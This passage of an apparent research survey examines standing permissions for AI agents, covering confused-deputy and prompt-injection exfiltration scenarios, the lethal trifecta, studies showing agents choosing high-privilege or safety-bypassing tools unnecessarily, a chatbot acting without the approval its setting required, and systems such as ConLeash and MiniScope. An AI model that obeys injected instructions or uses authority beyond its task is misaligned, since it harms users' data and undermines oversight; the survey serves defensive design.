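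This reply succeeds against anyone who demands approval item by item, but it is less effective against the third premise. A bookkeeper who finds a hospital letter among the receipts will normally put it aside, because she understands the job as well as the words. A path rule doesn't capture the purpose of the job, and although the model may notice that a letter is medical, nothing in the grant requires it to stop. Approving a class is a reasonable way to consent to later members as long as the description matches the owner's purpose. With the hospital letters it no longer does, and nothing would alert the owner to the mismatch.

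### Authority that someone else can borrow

Access that an agent would never use on its own can also cause harm, because somebody else may get the agent to use it. *The Confused Deputy*, by Hardy, gives the classic example, which involves a folder-wide permission. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler (a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run) kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. To let it write them, the company gave it permission to write any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive extra output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

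A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. A check for the billing file's name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and he asks whether programmers would have to change the compiler "whenever new files are added". In his view, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. The company added a way to choose between them, but some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

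His solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability, for the statistics file. A user who wanted output written to another file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, which they could do only if they already had one. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free from confused deputy attacks.

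Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. An agent can be misled by a sentence in anything it reads, whereas the compiler in the original example could be misled only by a file name in one field. Each new file that a standing permission covers is therefore a risk in two ways, since it may contain a secret that an attacker wants or text that the attacker uses to get one.

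An assessment of an agent's authority therefore needs to cover what the agent can do as well as what it has done. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority at a given time as every operation it can bring about on each resource at that time, whether directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Zhou and Zhang similarly want tests of agents to count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour that testers observe. Even without agents, the gap between possible and observed behaviour can be very large. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged.

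### Harmless grants that are dangerous together

Suppose the owner lets the assistant read the scanned papers on Monday, read anything sent to a new address for bills on Wednesday, and answer suppliers by email on Friday. Each request is sensible, and each prompt describes it accurately. But by Friday, a stranger can write to the address for bills, ask the assistant to look something up in the scanned papers, and have the answer emailed.

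In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow an instruction in the untrusted content to collect the private data and send it out. The agent in the reported GitHub leak had all three.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

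- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a job requires an agent to read untrusted content, access private data and communicate externally, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. Its developers can let it read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The last option is probably the most useful for bills, which come from many senders but are forwarded to only a few recipients.

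The rule applies to a session because text that a model has read stays in its context. Withdrawing access to the scanned papers on Thursday does not remove their text from a session that is still open, so the order in which an owner withdraws and grants access matters. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session keep its properties until the system discards its context. In their scheme, each new permission also uses more of a limited budget as the session approaches the forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the three properties that the session already has, a permission uses 1/(1 − φ) times its normal amount. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses any permission that would add the third. They have not yet tested whether agents would respond sensibly to these increases.

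A pattern-scoped grant can give an assistant the missing property without any new approval. Suppose an assistant may read the Scans folder and send email. While the folder contains only what the household has scanned, the assistant has two of the three properties. If someone then sets the mail program to save all incoming attachments in Scans, the folder starts to contain text written by strangers, and the assistant has all three. No prompt appears, because no permission has changed. A check on combinations therefore has to look at what the covered sets contain now, not just what they contained at approval. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined access as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

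Meta says that the rule does not address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges in general, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It also admits that the rule suits some useful jobs badly, including background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. This is a problem for standing grants, because people give them mainly so that the agent can work unsupervised.

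### Whether agents leave spare authority alone

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether eleven models use authority they don't need when nobody is attacking the agent. Its 544 simulated scenarios cover areas such as business, databases and healthcare. Each gives the agent a task and six tools, three with low privilege and three with high privilege, any of which can complete the task by itself. Two language models, and then human reviewers, checked that each tool was sufficient. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The low-privilege tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the high-privilege tools skips them by writing directly to the database.

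The agent had five turns. The low-privilege tools at first returned temporary errors unrelated to privilege, such as a failed connection. A run counted as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool while at least one low-privilege tool remained untried. The share of over-privileged runs ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures often prompted agents to use high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

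Agents most often chose tools that gave them unneeded administrator rights or bypassed a safety check. They were usually least likely to choose a tool that acted on more users or resources than the task required. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 42% for administrator rights, 46% for bypassing a safety check and 13% for acting on too many users or resources. The last figure is mildly reassuring about pattern-scoped grants, whose excess lies mostly in the number of resources, but the same rate for Qwen3-8B was still 37%.

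Yang and colleagues gave a small model ordinary safety training, which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed at privilege itself lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026. When they removed the errors, two Qwen models used a high-privilege tool in only 8% and 6% of scenarios. With the errors, the same models made over-privileged choices in 57% and 63%. They also found that the original measure misses many uses of high-privilege tools, because it stops counting once the agent has tried each low-privilege tool, even though a second call to any of them would have succeeded. Kimi K2.5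 made over-privileged choices in 18% of scenarios by that measure, but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87%. Giving up on the low-privilege tools after three failures is easier to excuse than never trying them, but either way the agent uses authority the task did not need.

The follow-up also tested a simple remedy: adding each tool's privilege to its description, as a class and a cost from 1 to 10. This roughly halved over-privileged choices by Qwen3.5-397B, from 38% to 19%. On most of the models, however, the agents mainly tried more low-privilege tools first and then used a high-privilege one anyway. A label in the same format that gave the tool's response time did not reduce over-privileged choices on any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a high-privilege tool, but it finished only 20% of the tasks, because it usually tried each low-privilege tool once and then reported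 the failure.

Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models may behave differently. The follow-up used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft its labels but did not test it as an agent. The best result came from combining the labels with an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry before moving to higher privilege. Qwen3.5-397B then finished 51% of the tasks without a high-privilege tool, up from 19%. In 39% of scenarios, it still used a high-privilege tool when a low-privilege one would have worked.

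## What people approve and what products offer them

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before every file change and every shell command. As a result, users could not start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Permission decisions are harder for email. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a message that asks an assistant for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. A user who gets dozens of such messages a day can answer a prompt for each one or give the assistant standing permission. How much safety the user loses by giving standing permission depends partly on how well they would have answered the prompts.

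### What a 93% approval rate shows

Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. The figure comes from a single clause in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which doesn't give the number of users or prompts, the period, or how risky the requests were.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that anyone was careless. Suppose a user should refuse 7 of every 100 prompts. Someone who reads them all and refuses exactly those 7 has the same approval rate as someone who refuses 7 at random, but the second person approves an average of 6.5 of the 7 bad requests. The rate also excludes actions that a saved allow rule let through without a prompt.

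According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of commands but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also gives users more to object to. They can reject one because it is clumsy, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

The same article reports an experiment that gives better evidence, because Anthropic knew the correct answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second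 model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

The testers had less reason to read carefully than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the stakes were the same throughout a session, so low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse. If fatigue does, the number of prompts in one sitting probably matters more than the total. The owner of the Scans folder would get four prompts a week about new files, which would probably be less tiring than fifty in an afternoon.

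In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. The practitioners said that how closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time they had and the consequences of the action.

### When people write the rules first

Yan tested whether people control an agent better if they settle such questions before it starts. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. They all supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day, in which it sorted their email and calendar, got them to the airport and finalized their trip plans. It attempted 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's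 private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan compared three designs:

- **Case by case.** The participant allowed or denied every action.
- **Automatic review.** A model decided before the study which actions could run and which needed the participant's approval. It let 8 run and referred 10, including all 7 overreach actions.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, all required, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

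Yan fixed each action's category in advance, so mistakes by the tool classifier in Yan's proxy could not affect the comparison.

| | Case by case | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
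| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The standing rules reduced prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all the required actions under every design. Because people needed time to set the rules, the time saved over case-by-case approval was too small to distinguish from chance.

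The protection was weak mostly because participants approved most of the overreach prompts they still received. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 133. The "never" rules stopped 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run, so a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. If the participants had approved prompts at the case-by-case group's rate of 40%, the standing-rules group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, much the same as the case-by-case group.

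It is unclear why they approved so many. Part of the gap between 67% and 40% could be a selection effect. Someone firmly opposed to an assistant reading her messages, for example, could choose "never" and would then see no prompt to refuse. But a selection effect can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because that figure includes the actions that "never" rules stopped.

Participants were also reluctant to rule things out in advance. All of the actions that used private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything the task required. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know what would come up that day, and in other categories "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. Participants also often went against their earlier opinions when prompted. They approved 24 of the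 56 prompts for overreach that they had said the assistant should never attempt.

The study has some weaknesses. Yan first assigned participants to the designs at random, then recruited more and put them all in the standing-rules group. Among those assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and case-by-case approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create the gap. However, only 16 of them used standing rules. The comparison of answers to prompts is conditional, because participants in the standing-rules group saw only the prompts that their own "ask" rules produced. The day was scripted, with no real money or messages at risk, and the three designs differed in several ways at once.

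The study also provides little evidence about how dangerous a broad standing grant is, because it had only 10 "allow" rules. It is better evidence that people without a software background rarely give such a grant when asked on a form to decide in advance.

### Using one answer for later cases

Phone permissions are a compromise between constant prompts and rules written in advance. The system asks the user the first time an app requests something, such as the user's location, and reuses the answer afterwards. In the first of two field studies of phone permissions, *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues recorded how apps used protected resources on 36 people's phones. At least 80% of participants would have liked to prevent at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests.

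The second study, in 2017, followed 131 people and compared ask-on-first-use with a program that predicted each decision from its circumstances and the person's past behaviour. The program was wrong 3.2% of the time, while reusing the first answer produced about four times as many errors. The researchers attributed the difference to the fact that an app's first request may come in quite different circumstances from later ones. Phones at that time had a short, fixed list of resources to protect, whereas an agent keeps encountering new kinds of data.

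Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried prediction with agents. They recruited 205 people, kept the answers of 203, and asked each of them to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tool. There were four possible answers:

- Yes, always share
- Yes, but ask me next time
- No, but ask me next time
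- No, never share

Each participant answered 20 of these questions, and in 5 of them the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. "Always share" made up 34% of the answers overall, ranging from 22% for finance to 56% for entertainment. Participants overshared more often than they undershared, especially when they misjudged what the task required. When they thought unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

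The answers also show how broad a rule can be and still match a person's choices. For entertainment and smart-home devices, about 85% of participants either shared everything or refused everything, so one rule for each area would have matched all their answers. For shopping, finance and travel, between 32% and 44% were that consistent. These figures may still overstate the demand for standing permissions, because about half of the answers about finance were "Yes, but ask me next time". An area such as travel can also include very different requests. Participants chose "always share" in 44% of decisions about the calendar, but in only 18% of decisions about files in online storage, which in the travel questions meant documents such as passport scans.

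Wu and colleagues then built a program to predict these answers. It gives a language model the user's earlier decisions as examples and combines the model's prediction with the choices of similar users. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those where it was most confident. Without any history from the user, its accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved that by 10.8%.

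These scores measure agreement with what people chose. A program that learns well from people who share too much will also share too much. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn designers of permission systems that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

Janus is a test system for comparing ways of involving the user. Brigham and colleagues built six permission assistants and ran them in three scenarios with three synthetic responders, which are programs that stand in for users. Input from the user could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No assistant was best in every setting. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan's summary of the results, a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one. For example, a user who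 sends family reunion details to her cousin may not want the assistant to answer everyone who claims to be family. ConLeash, another research system, is designed to avoid this problem by reusing an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments.

The responders were programs, so the comparison is reliable only to the extent that they responded as people would. Brigham and colleagues conclude that designers have to plan for how people really behave, including their fatigue from too many prompts.

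### What researchers propose and companies sell

The 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed have three main aims, but none achieves all three. Twelve try to reduce the user's work. Eleven base their rules on formal methods, so that each rule has an exact meaning. Twelve enforce permissions predictably, through ordinary code or by asking the user, rather than leaving the decision to a model.

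The proposals that require the least from users take no rules from them. Five of these predict a policy from the user's request and its context. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others update their policies from users' answers but don't let users prevent or undo an update. Michael and Roesner object that such systems treat one decision as valid in all later circumstances, the assumption that caused errors on phones.

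The five commercial agents tested in May and June 2026 let users change most permissions, but otherwise tended towards two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and the testers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings and freely took actions that needed approval in the chat mode. Codex had an automatic reviewer, off by default, that covered either all of a session's tools or none of them.

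The Claude chatbot had a separate setting for each permission, but under "Needs approval" it sometimes let an action run without asking the user or telling them that it had made the decision itself. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026.

Anthropic has since moved further towards automatic review. In August, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode applies the user's permission rules first, so an action covered by a narrow allow rule still runs without review.

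The model that reviews the remaining actions has to determine what the user's words authorise, and a standing grant raises the same difficulty. Anthropic tested an early version of the model on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the model let 17% of them through. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Sometimes the model treated one earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the next. Anthropic advises people to keep checking high-stakes changes themselves.

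### The rules in real settings files

Programmers who grow tired of prompts can save broad allow rules. In January 2026, the security company UpGuard (2026) published its analysis of 18,470 local Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub projects. Each file holds a user's permissions for one project. The table shows how many files contained certain broad rules.

| What the agent may do without a prompt | Share of files |
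|---|---|
| Run any `find` command, which searches for files | 29.0% |
| Run any `rm` command, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| Run any `curl` command, which sends and fetches data over the internet | 21.3% |
| Run any `git push` command, which uploads changes to a shared project | 19.7% |
| Run any program written in Python | 14.5% |
| Run any program in Node.js, which runs JavaScript | 14.4% |

The rules for Python and Node.js are much broader than they look, because the agent can write a program and then run it under the rule. Only 1.1% of the files contained any deny rules.

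These files are not a random sample. Developers usually keep them out of shared code, and those who published them may be less careful than others or have been working on low-stakes projects. A saved rule also doesn't show that the agent ever used it. But Anthropic's figures from June 2026 suggest that broad rules are common among users in general. They show that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. One would expect these numbers to be higher than those in UpGuard's table, since a person who works on several projects has several files and may have saved a broad rule in only one.

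Yan's participants chose "allow" for only 10 of their 140 rules, so these programmers seem far more willing to give standing grants. The programmers know the commands better, and they may work on projects where they can undo most mistakes. Timing probably matters too, since Yan's participants set their rules before they had seen any prompts from the assistant, while Claude Code offers "don't ask again" in the middle of the work, when one click will end the interruptions. According to UpGuard, the rule Claude Code proposes can be as broad as permission to run any Python script, so how broad a saved rule is depends partly on what the product suggested.

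The limits people describe don't always match the permissions in these files. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners were fairly comfortable with bounded, low-risk access but stricter about destructive actions. In UpGuard's sample, more than a fifth of the permission files let the agent delete files without asking. The two studies covered different people, so some of the developers in UpGuard's sample may never have shared that caution. Others may have approved a few harmless deletions and accepted the rule that Claude Code proposed.

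Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, because otherwise the commands they allow would never reach the reviewer. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, even if she saved them months earlier and has forgotten them.

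## Turning one approval into a rule of limited width

When a user approves an action and asks not to be prompted again, the permission system has to turn one example into a rule. Suppose a programmer lets her agent run `npm run test`. She would probably accept the same tests tomorrow, and a run of just one test file. She might not accept `npm run deploy`, which in many projects publishes the software, and the system can't determine whether she would from her approval of the tests.

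Let P be the later actions the user would let run without a prompt, and W the actions the saved rule covers. Actions in P but not in W produce prompts she doesn't need. Actions in W but not in P run even though she would have wanted to refuse them or at least be asked. The software can work out W exactly, but its only evidence about P is her past answers.

The narrowest rule covers only the exact action the user approved. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, call this overfitting, the statistical term for fitting a model too closely to its examples to help with new cases. Agents often vary their calls slightly, for example with a new temporary file name, so the list of exact rules keeps growing and the prompts continue. These repeated prompts also reduce safety, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after they had answered many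 prompts.

### The options on the screen

In most products, the options in the prompt limit how wide the rule can be. Claude Code's option for `npm test *`, for example, covers no other script. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the answer would allow. If a user chooses it for `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because `git status` only reads and needs no approval. One answer to a compound command can save up to five rules.

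In a forum post, *Antigravity CLI*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity describes a permission prompt for `npm run test`. The user could allow the command once, and be asked again the next time, or allow `npm run` for the session or always. The user wanted to allow just `npm run test` permanently and asked for a workaround. Since `npm run` can start any script the project defines, the wider rule would also have covered a deployment script.

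VS Code offers more widths. Microsoft's *Your first agent session* lists a command prefix, the exact command and all commands, and the user separately chooses how long the approval lasts. For files, the user can approve the selected file or, in some cases, a folder. "Folder" here means the nearest Git repository containing the file, if there is one, so an approval prompted by one file can cover the whole project. Kiro, Amazon's code editor, suggests a pattern such as `git add *`, which the user can edit before saving. In Codex, the agent that will use the permission may propose the prefix itself, so OpenAI's instruction to review it carefully seems wise.

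An editable pattern gives the user the most control, but only if she can read patterns. It also describes the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command does.

### A boundary with four parts

ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues built, derives its options from the effect of a call. It sits between the agent's application and the MCP servers and summarises each call as a boundary with four parts:

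- **Input scope:** where the data comes from. The classes are one exact file, its parent folder, the local machine, the internal network, the public internet and the agent's own context.
- **Output destination:** where the data goes, in the same classes.
- **Data sensitivity:** whether the call handles sensitive data.
- **Effects:** whether the call reads, writes, deletes, runs code or starts another program.

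When an agent searches a sales folder for prices, it takes its input from that folder and returns the results to its own context. The data is ordinary, and the agent only reads it.

ConLeash then compares the new boundary with those the user has already allowed. If the new call has input i, output o, sensitivity s and effects E, and an allowed boundary has i′, o′, s′ and E′, the new one lies within the allowed one when

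i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, s ⊆ s′ and E ⊆ E′.

All four conditions must hold. For places, ⊑ means "is no wider than". A file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the local machine. For sensitivity and effects, ⊆ means the allowed set includes everything the call needs, so permission to read and write covers a call that only reads.

The ordering is partial, so some boundaries can't be ranked against each other. Permission to read files anywhere on the machine covers more locations than permission to delete files in one folder, but reading has a smaller effect than deleting. Neither permission covers the other. A system that gave each action a single risk score would have to rank one above the other, and approving the higher-scored action could then accidentally allow the other.

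ConLeash treats the internal network as narrower than the public internet, which is debatable. A permission for the internet therefore also covers internal servers, as far as the location classes are concerned. That makes sense for sending data, since a user who lets an agent publish something would usually let it share it with colleagues, but less sense for reading, because a company's internal pages are usually more private than the public web.

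The location classes are also too coarse to distinguish two folders in the same project. ConLeash therefore stores a concrete path pattern, such as `/project/src/*`, with the boundary, and a later call must match both. If several saved rules cover a call, the most specific one applies. If the most specific rules conflict, ConLeash asks the user.

### Three requests after one search

In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent answering a customer's question about a product asks to search `/project/sales/` for prices. ConLeash offers to allow searches of the current file only or of the parent folder, and the user chooses the folder. The saved boundary allows the agent to read in that folder as long as the data is ordinary and the results go to the agent's context. The table shows what happens to three later requests, assuming none involves sensitive data or sends anything outside the agent's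 context.

| Later request | Place | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search `/project/sales/` for discounts | Within the approved folder | Read, as approved | Runs |
| Search `/home/` for price lists | Wider than the approved folder | Read, as approved | Prompts |
| Delete an old price list in `/project/sales/` | Within the approved folder | Delete, not approved | Prompts |

In an ordinary MCP application, "always allow" depends only on the tool's name, so if the user had chosen it for the search tool, the second search would have run without a prompt. The deletion would have run too if the same tool handled both searching and deleting. Sensitivity can also trigger a prompt even when the place and the effect match, so ConLeash would prompt the user again if the agent tried to read a file of passwords in the sales folder.

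Each prompt again lets the user choose how widely her approval applies. She can widen the path from one file to all the files in its folder, or to everything beneath a higher folder. She can also widen one of the abstract parts. These choices are independent, so allowing deletion in the sales folder doesn't let the agent delete anything elsewhere without asking.

Li and colleagues considered letting software choose the width, ideally by finding the fewest rules that reproduce all of the user's earlier decisions. For example, approvals for `main.py` and `utils.py` would merge into one rule for the folder that contains both. But if the user has only ever said yes, a single rule that allows everything would reproduce her decisions, and no set of rules could be smaller. Her approvals don't show what she would refuse. ConLeash avoids this problem by generating a few candidate rules and letting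 her choose.

### Prohibitions and sensitive data

Separate approvals can still together allow something the user never wanted, so ConLeash also lets her set prohibitions in ordinary language that no later approval can override. In the sales example, she begins the session with "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". Later she allows a search of `/home/`, and the agent finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash blocks the email without prompting her, even if she has separately approved the search and the email tool.

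To do this, it has to recognise that the archive contains the sensitive file. ConLeash starts with the places the user has marked as sensitive, along with its own classification of each call, and updates its labels after every step:

- When a call reads or writes data, the destination receives the source's label.
- When a call runs code or starts a program, ConLeash marks the output as sensitive whatever the input was, because it can't tell what the program did.
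- When a call deletes a resource, ConLeash drops that resource's label.

This directly addresses the problem of grants that are harmless separately but dangerous together, at least for data that is labeled correctly from the start. But under the cautious second rule, the report from running a project's tests counts as sensitive, so the agent may need fresh approval to send it to a colleague even if it is harmless.

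A language model translates each prohibition into Datalog, a logic language whose programs always finish. A separate model call writes test cases, such as an email that the rule should block, and ConLeash rejects any translation that fails them. This catches many errors, but it would miss an error that appears in both the translation and the tests.

### How well ConLeash worked

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 traces (recorded sequences of tool calls) that covered 13 real MCP servers and contained 3,538 steps. In 203 traces, every call stayed within what the user had allowed. In 640, a call crossed a boundary, and in 141, a call broke a prohibition. ConLeash let through 98.3% of the benign calls and caught 99.4% of the escalations.

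ConLeash caught every boundary crossing, so the missed escalations all involved prohibitions. For example, it missed escalations for "never add external attendees to calendar events" because the rule language cannot distinguish a company's own email addresses from other people's. Errors also accumulate over a long task. ConLeash made every decision correctly in 96.1% of traces that used one server, but in only 82.6% of those that used several.

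A language model wrote the traces, and Li and colleagues derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The scores therefore show that the software applies its definition of a boundary accurately, but not whether people would draw the boundaries in the same places.

The second test used 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Li and colleagues labelled 291 of the 1,435 tool calls as boundary crossings, and ConLeash found 278 of them (95.5%). In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. An "always allow" rule for the tool or server would have caught none of the crossings, since it ignores each call's arguments. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it checks for dangerous actions and doesn't compare each call with the user's earlier approvals.

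However, a boundary crossing isn't necessarily unwanted. About one call in five was a crossing, or nearly six per session, and ConLeash prompts for each one it finds. Li and colleagues don't report how many prompts were unnecessary in these sessions, so it is hard to say how much work ConLeash would have made for the developers.

In a user study, 16 people each used both ConLeash and an ordinary prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Saved boundaries let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new question. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. When asked to imagine that a model judged an action safe but ConLeash would prompt them, all 16 favored ConLeash's decision. Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three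 failed because of vague wording such as "don't touch my photos".

People were much more willing to give standing grants when the grants were narrow, which is encouraging because a narrow grant avoids prompts without allowing everything the tool can do. But the participants may have been unusually careful because a researcher was watching by video. Before the study, 13 of them had said that they use "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, yet with the ordinary prompt they seldom chose it. The published results also don't show how often participants refused the escalations built into the tasks. A new prompt at the boundary protects the user only if she reads it, and people with standing rules in Yan's study approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

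The largest technical weakness is that a language model extracts the boundary from each call. The comparison that follows is deterministic logic, but it can't correct a wrong description. When the model described a later use of a tool more strictly than the use the user had approved, ConLeash prompted the user unnecessarily. The opposite error could let an escalation through. Extraction is also slow, taking 4.69 seconds per call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the decision. At about 29 calls, the average for the real sessions, extraction would add more than two minutes. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing descriptions in advance would remove most of this delay. The rule language also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today".

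### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

ConLeash widens a permission from a single call, whereas *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's plan for the whole task and looks for the smallest set of permissions that covers it. It works with OAuth scopes, which are named bundles of permissions attached to a token that lets software act on a user's account. Each service's documentation lists the methods, or operations, that a scope allows. MiniScope places one scope above another in a hierarchy if the first allows everything the second does and more.

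For each plan, MiniScope solves a small optimisation problem. Let x_v be 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it does not, and let c_v be the number of methods that the scope allows. MiniScope minimises

Σ c_v x_v

on condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. It then asks the user to allow any scopes she hasn't already granted, for one operation, for the session or always.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the smallest total number of allowed methods. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope allows the first call and four other methods, and another allows the second call and four others, for a total of ten. A third scope that allows both calls and four other methods has a total of six.

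This procedure can reveal that an agent's plan has changed. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks her agent to reply to an email, and the agent gets permission to read her mail. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to request full access to the mailbox, and the user can see that something is wrong.

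Language models were less reliable when they chose the scopes themselves. Given the plan and the list of scopes, the commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases, and the open models in 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods but needed only 32. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

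MiniScope tends to err by allowing too much within a scope. Permission to send a Slack message normally covers messages to anyone in the workspace, even if the plan names one colleague. MiniScope offers no protection if an attacker persuades the agent to use the same method with a different recipient. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level because they feared that more detailed questions would lead people to approve everything. MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. If the plan includes an unnecessary deletion, the smallest set of permissions for it will include deletion, and only the user can object.

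Some tasks also have no single "smallest" grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 3.2% of Google tasks and roughly 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services, several grants were each sufficient, none could be narrowed without blocking the task, and none contained another. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates in real use may differ.

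One Google task is to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, a database service. Two permissions will do:

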